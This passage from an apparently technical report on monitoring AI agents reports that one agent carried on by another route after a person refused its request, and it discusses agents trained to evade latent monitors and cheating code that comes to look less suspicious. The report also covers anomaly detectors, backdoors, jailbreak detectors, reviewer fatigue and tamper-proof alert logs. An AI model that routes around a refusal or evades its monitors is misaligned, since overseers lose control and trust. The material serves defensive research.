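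Activation distance alone did slightly worse, with a recall of 56% at a 10% false alarm rate. That gives a precision of 23% if there are 50 failures and 5% if there are 10.

These figures are rough. They come from 144 failures and only 21 successes, so a 5% false alarm rate means flagging about one successful run. They also assume that an agent that fails 5% of the time fails in the same detectable ways as one that fails 87% of the time.

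The monitor can still be useful despite its low precision. The airline's staff would find 32 of the 50 failures by reading the 127 flagged runs, compared with about six by reading 127 runs at random. However, staff reading the flagged runs would have to stay alert while three out of four turned out to be fine.

### How false alarms add up over a run

An agent that takes 50 steps gives the monitor 50 chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a good run has a 1% chance of triggering one, and the steps are independent, the probability of a run with no false alarms is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The monitor therefore flags about 39% of good runs. To flag only 10%, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.21% per step.

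Steps in a real run aren't independent, because each one shares most of its conversation with the one before, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs. With a 1% false alarm rate at every step of a 50-step run, the share of good runs flagged could be anywhere from 1%, if the same runs trigger alarms at every step, to 50%, if no run triggers more than one. An operator can't work out this share from the step-level rate alone.

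Calibrating on whole runs avoids the problem. The operator records the highest score that each held-out good run reached, then sets the threshold at the 90% quantile of those maximums. A run raises an alert exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so about 10% of good runs will raise one, regardless of how the steps are related. Sadhuka and colleagues use this method, as do Naagarajan and Streif. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on full robot runs for the same reason.

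The new runs also have to be about as long as the old ones for the false alarm rate to hold. If steps were independent and an agent's tasks grew from 50 steps to 100, a false alarm rate of 10% per run would rise to 19%. The robot guarantee therefore covers only runs up to a fixed length.

Park and colleagues let the threshold change during the run. At each moment, it equals the average score of successful runs plus a margin, which is wider where those scores vary more. This suits robots, whose successful runs tend to go through the same stages at similar times, but a conversation about a cancelled flight has no such schedule.

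### Adding up weak evidence

A run can go wrong through many slightly odd steps, none of which would cross a threshold alone. Dubey's monitor accumulates such evidence with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a standard way to detect a change in a stream of measurements. It predicts each step's telemetry from the steps before and measures how wrong the prediction was:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the prediction error at step t, scaled so that normal steps average 0, and κ is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at each step. In a good run, the sum keeps falling back to zero. If κ is 0.5 and every step has an error of 1, the sum grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 5 after ten steps. Dubey sets the threshold using the highest sum from each good run, so this calibration is also run-level.

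In a test on tasks with known answers, Dubey's monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 good runs (17%). On the same runs, two much simpler checks together caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the good runs. One recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every required call. An airline, for example, should check automatically that a rebooked passenger has a ticket before it assigns staff to review novelty alerts. Novelty detection is more useful for failures that nobody has thought to write a check for.

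Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, accumulate evidence by betting. Their monitor uses rules about visible events, such as repeated failed actions, instead of activations. At each step, at least one rule fires or none does. The evidence E starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it at each step by

exp(λX) ÷ (1 − p + p·exp(λ))

where X is 1 if a rule fires and 0 if not, p is a tolerated firing rate and λ is the size of the bet. In their experiment p was 0.78 and λ was about 0.33, so a step where a rule fires multiplies the evidence by 1.07 and any other step multiplies it by 0.77. If rules fire on exactly 78% of steps, the average multiplier is 1, as in a fair game.

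The monitor intervenes when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 1%. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 dollars. If the chance were higher, gamblers who planned to stop at 100 dollars would end up with more than one dollar on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. This limit holds however often the monitor checks, so it can check after every step and still keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%.

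Chen and colleagues tested the method on 120 programming tasks with a small coding agent, Ministral 3 8B. The method stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, a recall of 30% and a false alarm rate of 14%. The false alarm rate can exceed 1% because they also allowed a tenth of successful runs in the training data to exceed the tolerated firing rate. Their guarantee assumes that future successes are exchangeable with past successes, and future failures with past failures. It also assumes that removing one training run would barely change how the learned rules behave on most runs.

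Of the 32 runs the monitor stopped, 29 were failures, but this is mostly because 82% of the agent's runs failed. If an agent failed 5% of the time and the monitor had the same recall and false alarm rate, only about 10% of the stopped runs would be failures.

Sadhuka and colleagues bet on numerical scores, which would suit activation distances better. They measure the evidence against a run by how many times as likely its scores so far are in failing runs as in successful ones. If the operator knew this ratio exactly, no other bet would accumulate evidence against failing runs faster. But estimating it requires labelled failures, which a pure novelty detector doesn't have.

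Betting can also detect drift if the operator applies it to a stream of runs instead of the steps of one run. Li and colleagues use it this way to test whether a detector is rejecting more inputs than it should. Suppose a monitor normally flags 10% of runs, and the operator bets that the rate has risen to 20%. Each alert then doubles the evidence, and each run without an alert multiplies it by 0.89. The evidence typically reaches 100 after about 80 runs if the true rate has risen to 22%, and after about 23 runs if it has risen to 39%. Someone then has to read a sample of the alerts to find out whether the traffic has changed or the agent has started failing.

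### When a review is worth its cost

A low false alarm rate doesn't guarantee that the interruptions are worth their cost. To work that out, let q be the probability that a decision is wrong. Letting it go ahead costs q × (cost of a failure) on average. Sending it to a person costs the price of a review, assuming that the reviewer always corrects the mistake. The operator should therefore escalate when

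q × cost of a failure > cost of a review

or equivalently when q is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a failure. If a review costs $4 and a wrong booking costs $200, the airline should review any decision with more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this cut-off is the only one that minimises expected loss if the probabilities are accurate, and that the loss rises as the probabilities become more biased in either direction. Language models estimate these probabilities poorly. They overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

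Neither a raw novelty score nor a conformal p-value can replace q, the probability of failure. A raw score of 1.6 is a distance, and a p-value of 0.05 means that about 5% of good runs score at least this high. The probability of failure also depends on how common failures are and how many of them score this high, and good runs contain no information about either.

The operator has to learn q from outcomes, by grouping past runs by score and counting the failures in each group. Here are invented results for 1,000 runs with 50 failures, in line with the combined detector's performance at a 10% false alarm rate:

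| Novelty score | Runs | Failures | Share that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.0 | 573 | 6 | 1% |
| 1.0 to 1.3 | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Above 1.3 | 127 | 32 | 25% |

With a 2% cut-off, the airline should review every run above 1.0, not just those above 1.3. Reviewing the middle group costs $1,200 and prevents $2,400 of losses, while reviewing the lowest group would cost $2,292 and prevent only $1,200. The table would also show if the ranking were reversed, as in the cases Saghir found, because the share of failures would then fall as the score rose.

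Such a table needs outcomes for runs that the monitor didn't flag. If staff check only the alerts, the airline will never learn how many failed runs score below 1.3, so they should also check a random sample of low-scoring runs.

If reviewers catch only a share r of mistakes, a review prevents r × q × (cost of a failure), so the cut-off rises to (cost of a review) / (r × cost of a failure). At r = 50%, the airline's cut-off doubles to 4%, and reviewing the middle group only just breaks even.

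### A fixed threshold or a fixed number of reviews

The cost rule may send staff more runs than they can review. In the example, it sends them 427 of 1,000. The airline could instead have staff review the highest-scoring runs first and stop when they run out of time. If it uses a threshold, Naagarajan and Streif recommend basing it on how many alerts the team can handle.

In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) sent a fixed share of hard maths problems to a person, using the length of the model's reasoning to choose which ones. To send 10% of problems, they set the cut-off at the 90% quantile of observed lengths. Sending the 7.5% with the longest reasoning cut Qwen3-235B's error rate on the remaining problems from 3% to 1%. The method didn't help OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson assumed that the person answers every problem instantly and correctly.

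A ranking handles drift better than a fixed threshold. If every score rises by one standard deviation, a fixed threshold sends about 370 of the airline's 950 good runs to staff instead of 95, while a ranking sends the same runs as before. But if the agent starts failing on half its runs, a team that reads the top 127 will still read 127, and it can't tell from the size of its queue that anything is wrong. The operator should therefore keep counting how many runs exceed the old threshold, even if staff review by rank.

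Ranking works only when the decision can wait. A list of yesterday's strangest runs is a good way to find passengers left without a seat, but it can't stop a refund that has already gone out. Decisions that can't be undone need a threshold applied before they take effect.

Naagarajan and Streif warn that an operator could also use the monitor to quietly drop failing runs instead of escalating them. They recommend keeping alerts in the audit trail so that anyone overseeing the system can see whether any have been filtered out.

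### How people handle many requests

All these calculations depend on what reviewers do with the alerts. Nobody in these studies reviewed novelty alerts, so the best evidence comes from people approving the actions of AI agents.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence for this, since most requests are harmless. If 6% of a monitor's alerts flagged real failures, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 94%.

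Anthropic's experiment is more convincing. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic ran the study to support a product that replaces human approval. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain the decline during a session.

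Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better performance in a short simulation for people who don't work in software. Participants supervised 18 actions by an assistant, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages. Those who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

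Another group in Yan's study saw only ten requests, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. The ten included all seven unwanted actions, but this group blocked only 54% of them. Raising the share of requests that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70% therefore brought no visible improvement. Uncertainty about what the assistant was allowed to do may explain this better than fatigue. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport, perhaps because it seemed helpful.

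Reviewers also seem to become less strict with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards all code. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were justified.

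Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reading permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

A failure is corrected only if the monitor flags it and a reviewer recognises it. If the airline's monitor flags 32 of 50 failures and staff recognise 60% of those, they correct about 19. If they recognise only 13.6%, they correct about four. Both recognition rates come from other tasks, so an operator should measure its own reviewers' rate by occasionally adding a known failure to the queue and recording whether the reviewer notices. It can also rotate reviewers, as Yu and colleagues suggest.

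An automated check could do some of the reviewer's work. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most testers approved. But recognising a dangerous command is easier than recognising an unfinished task. The language model that judged Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs did no better than chance, so an airline shouldn't let such a judge dismiss alerts without testing it first.

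### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees a distance of 1.6 knows that something is unusual but not what, and the distance is hard to turn into an explanation. Naagarajan and Streif used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active in failing runs and inactive in trusted ones, and found almost none. The signal was spread across the whole activation, so a monitor would have no single feature to report in an alert.

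Highlighting the step with the highest score may mislead the reviewer. In tests, that step matched the labelled point of failure in 53% of failed airline runs and 12% of failed retail runs, while always picking the last step matched it in 88% and 96%. The labels favour the last step, because when an agent gave up, they marked where it stopped. Still, a reviewer who reads only the highlighted step could easily miss that the agent never finished the job.

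Reviewers need to see more than the agent's command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that gave too little information, typically a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports, including some of those 31. Some users had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds of them.

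For the airline, a useful alert would start with the passenger's request, then show what the agent is about to change. For example, it might show that the agent will cancel a seat on the 9:10 flight, book one on the 14:30 and charge $85, and that the airline can't restore the original fare afterwards. If the run has ended, the alert should show any remaining problem, such as a passenger with no ticket. The reviewer also needs the tool results the agent relied on, to check whether it misread them. A nearest-neighbour detector could add the most similar trusted run for comparison.

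The reviewer should also be able to correct the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let people edit an action's details before approving it, as well as accept or reject it. Rejecting an action may not be enough to stop the agent. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If a staff member refuses a refund, the airline's software should block that refund whichever tool the agent tries next.

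## Whether the detectors hold up against deliberate evasion

A monitor misses some failures by accident, such as the fare rule that the airline's agent misreads every week. A miss is deliberate when a person or a training process has favoured the failure because it gets past the monitor. This can happen in three ways:

- An outsider writes the agent's inputs. For example, a passenger might word a message to obtain a refund that the fare doesn't allow.
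- Someone tampers with the agent's training so that it behaves normally until a certain phrase appears, then does what that person wants. Researchers call this a backdoor.
- The agent's own training rewards passing the monitor. Nobody has to intend harm, because training favours whatever earns the reward, including failures that look normal.

A monitor's error rate on ordinary failures doesn't predict how well it will catch deliberate evasion. Naagarajan and Streif's activation monitor caught 56% of ordinary failures at a 10% false alarm rate, but an outsider can try different attacks until one works, then repeat it. If the agent has a backdoor, the test runs don't contain the phrase that triggers it, so the measured rate doesn't include that failure. Training the agent against the monitor changes which failures remain. If an agent has 100 kinds of failure, the monitor catches 56 of them,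 and training removes exactly those, the monitor will catch none of the remaining 44.

An adversary, or a model optimised against the detector, can defeat activation-based novelty detection, according to Bailey, Serrano and colleagues' *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) and *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (September 2026). Adding a second activation detector would help little because these detectors tend to fail on the same tasks.

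### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues developed functional attribution to test whether a model handles an input with the same internal mechanism as inputs the operator trusts. The method makes many small changes to the model's weights and measures how each one affects the model's handling of different inputs, rather than comparing activations. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that disrupts one should also disrupt the other.

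The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's output for the new input and for each trusted input.
2. Change the weights slightly, then compute the loss for each recorded output, which is higher the less likely the changed model is to produce it.
3. Repeat this many times. Each change combines random noise, a small training step on clean data and a pull back towards the original weights.
4. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, and average the results. A low average marks the input as anomalous.

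Because the method uses the model's own outputs, the operator doesn't need to know the right answers. Here are invented losses for five changed versions of the airline's agent:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with trusted run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted rebooking | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | – |
| New rebooking, done normally | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
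| Record marked "rebooked" with no ticket | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The normal rebooking's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted run. The faked record's losses don't, even if its activations look ordinary.

Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work for backdoors because a backdoor that disturbed normal behaviour would show up in ordinary tests, so a hidden one has to rely mostly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal outputs. They checked this in an image classifier with only about 12,500 weights. The 208 directions that mattered most to trusted images accounted for 90% of normal images' sensitivity to weight changes. Reaching 90% for backdoored images took 1,605 directions. They caution that larger models may differ.

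The main test covered 25 combinations of backdoor and image collection. Each defence received a rating, where 0.5 means it changed nothing and 1 means it was perfect. For example, a defence that cut a backdoor's success rate by 90 percentage points but lowered normal accuracy by 4 points would score 0.93. Functional attribution averaged 0.93, and the next best defence averaged 0.83.

An operator should expect a rating somewhat below 0.93, because Keenan and colleagues used the test results to choose the threshold, and 0.93 is the best result from three ways of combining the correlations. The other two averaged 0.89 and 0.91, which still beat the alternatives. In these tests, the backdoor's trigger appeared in 5% of the training images. When it appeared in only 0.1%, the ratings fell to 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the best alternative.

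The language-model results bear more directly on evasion. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with a backdoor designed to evade a Mahalanobis detector. That detector's AUROC was 0.660, compared with 0.910 for the best activation-based detector and 1.000 for functional attribution. But the perfect score doesn't show how functional attribution would perform against a model trained to evade it, because this model was trained to evade activation distance.

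The method also can't replace novelty detection for inputs that are merely unfamiliar. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was given photographs of similar but new subjects, the method had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour detector.

Its main drawback is that it is slow. On one H100, a data-centre chip, it took about 12 seconds per example with Gemma 2 2B, while the activation-based detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds. With Llama 3.1 8B it took 26 seconds. At that speed, checking 1,000 airline runs of ten actions each would take three days. These times come from scoring 939 examples together, so checking one decision while a passenger waits would probably take longer than 26 seconds. The Gemma tests also used 313 trusted examples and 4,096 clean ones to guide the weight changes, far more than the handful of trusted runs an activation monitor can work with.

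Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor first, with a low threshold, and using functional attribution only on the runs it flags. For the 127 flagged runs in the earlier example, this would cut the time from three days to about nine hours. It would also remove much of the protection against evasion, because a run that evades the first monitor never reaches functional attribution. An airline that adopts this design should also apply functional attribution to a random sample of the runs that the first monitor didn't flag.

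### A rebuilt jailbreak detector

A detector that uses activations can still make evasion harder. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) rebuilt a detector that protects Llama-3-8B, a small open model, against jailbreak prompts. Their version uses Mahalanobis distance on a few measurements of the model's tendency to refuse. Its reference set contains plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests but no jailbreaks.

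The original JBShield had let through 0% of attacks in some published tests, but attackers who took the detector into account succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the rebuilt detector flagged all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had designed to defeat the original. At 1% false alarms, it flagged 81% of them.

The new detector was then tested against attackers who knew everything about it, including its threshold. The most successful attack worked on 7% of prompts and took about 13 times as much computation as the attack on the original detector. That is a large improvement, but an outsider who can choose among many requests may need only one success.

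The detector was less reliable on some jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to evade it. Of nine standard kinds, it caught every example of five, but only 72% of one kind and 58% of another, which uses natural-sounding prompts. All the results come from one model, and Derya and Sunar leave open whether the detector would work against attackers with deeper access to the model.

The 5% false alarm rate may not hold in real use either, because the harmless test prompts came from a curated collection of instructions. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used curated prompts to set the threshold for a different detector, also aiming for 5%. That detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

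### Signals that don't share the same activations

There is measured evidence that combining activations with a separate signal helps against deliberate evasion. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system combines a probe on the model's activations with a second language model trained to classify the text of the conversation.

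On about 7,000 exchanges from people attempting jailbreaks, averaging the probe's and the text classifier's scores let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. Combining two text classifiers helped less. The probe and the text classifier also ranked the exchanges less similarly than two text classifiers did, so they probably used partly different evidence.

People then spent about 1,700 hours attacking the production version, making roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. These results are good evidence that a combined system can withstand determined outsiders, but weak evidence that the probe was the reason. Attackers found five serious vulnerabilities in an earlier version without a probe, in 569,000 attempts. At that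 rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck.

The probe and the text classifier in Anthropic's system were both trained on labelled harmful examples, which a novelty detector doesn't have. The production version also runs the text classifier only on the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious. For actions that can't be undone, an airline should run both checks every time, so that evading one doesn't keep the other from running.

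A passenger's messages to the agent can influence both the text and the activations, but facts outside the conversation are harder to influence. Before the agent issues a refund, the airline's software can look up the fare, which the messages can't change, and check that the refund amount is allowed. Simple checks of this kind worked very well in Dubey's tests, though those tests covered ordinary failures rather than deliberate evasion.

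### Keeping the score out of training

If the novelty score never affects training, the agent gets no direct reward for looking normal. But an airline could select for low scores without noticing, by fine-tuning the agent on runs that the monitor passed or by picking the version that raises the fewest alerts.

Available evidence suggests this safeguard is worthwhile but incomplete. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers at Aether Research trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. In most runs they penalised the model when one monitor scored its work as suspicious, and they tracked several other monitors whose scores they did not use in training.

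Even when no monitor's score affected training, most monitors became slightly worse at telling cheating from honest work. Training against one monitor sometimes weakened the others much more. In one run, the AUROC of a strong language-model monitor not used in training fell from 0.996 to 0.810. But training against a strong monitor seemed to improve most of the others. The results come from one small model in one environment, and none of the monitors was a novelty detector.

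An operator should therefore test the monitor on known failures after each round of training, even if the training did not use the monitor's score. The operator should also reset the threshold, as after any update. In the Aether experiments, cheating often came to look less suspicious but could still be distinguished from honest work, so a new threshold could catch cases that the old one would miss.

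### Protecting the reference set

Anyone who can change a detector's reference set can change what it treats as normal. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on jailbreak detectors that compare each prompt with stored harmless and malicious examples. They replaced some of the malicious examples, kept the set the same size and recalculated the threshold each time. This alone could substantially change which jailbreaks a detector caught, and it sometimes improved detection of one kind while worsening detection of others. A pure novelty detector stores only normal examples, but its scores depend on them just as directly.

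Contamination of the trusted set does the most harm when it matches the failure the operator wants to catch. Keenan and colleagues added backdoored images to the trusted set for functional attribution. When 5% of the set contained the same backdoor as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with the simplest scoring rule and from 0.997 to 0.878 with another. When the 5% contained a different backdoor, the AUROC barely changed. Naagarajan and Streif's detector still worked when 30% of the runs in its reference set were failures, but nobody had chosen those failures for their effect on the detector.

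Besides checking outcomes, an airline should limit who can add runs and record where each one came from. Before using a new reference set, it can rescore a fixed collection of known failures and check whether any kind now passes. The experiments show why these controls are needed but didn't measure how well the controls work.

### Reviewing runs that the monitor passed

Random checks of unflagged runs work against all three kinds of evasion, because the chance of selecting a run doesn't depend on its score. This argument rests on arithmetic, not on experiments on evasion. If a share p of unflagged runs contains a failure, a reviewer who reads n of them at random has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of reading at least one run with a failure.

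| Share of unflagged runs with a hidden failure | Runs reviewed | Chance of encountering one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

If reviewers recognise only 60% of the failures they read, as in Yan's simulation, the chance of finding at least one failure in 300 runs at the 1% failure rate falls from 95% to 84%.

Random checks therefore tend to reveal regular evasion but often miss a single attack. A backdoor that nobody has triggered yet won't appear in any sample. The airline can improve its odds by sampling more heavily from runs that moved money or changed many bookings. It should choose the runs after they finish, so that neither the agent nor a passenger can tell which ones a person will read.

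### An alert log that nobody can quietly filter

Someone who can delete the alert can evade review without changing the detector's score. Naagarajan and Streif recommend keeping alerts in the audit trail, which addresses this problem, but they didn't test it.

An airline could store the log on a system that neither the agent nor the team responsible for its success rate can edit. Each entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so changing or deleting an entry creates a mismatch. An auditor should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, because someone able to rewrite the whole log could otherwise recalculate all the fingerprints to match.

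The log should contain a score for every run, including those that raised no alert. If the booking system shows 1,000 runs and the log has 990 scores, someone has to explain the missing ten. The log should also record every change to the threshold or the reference set, since raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.6 would suppress many alerts without deleting any.
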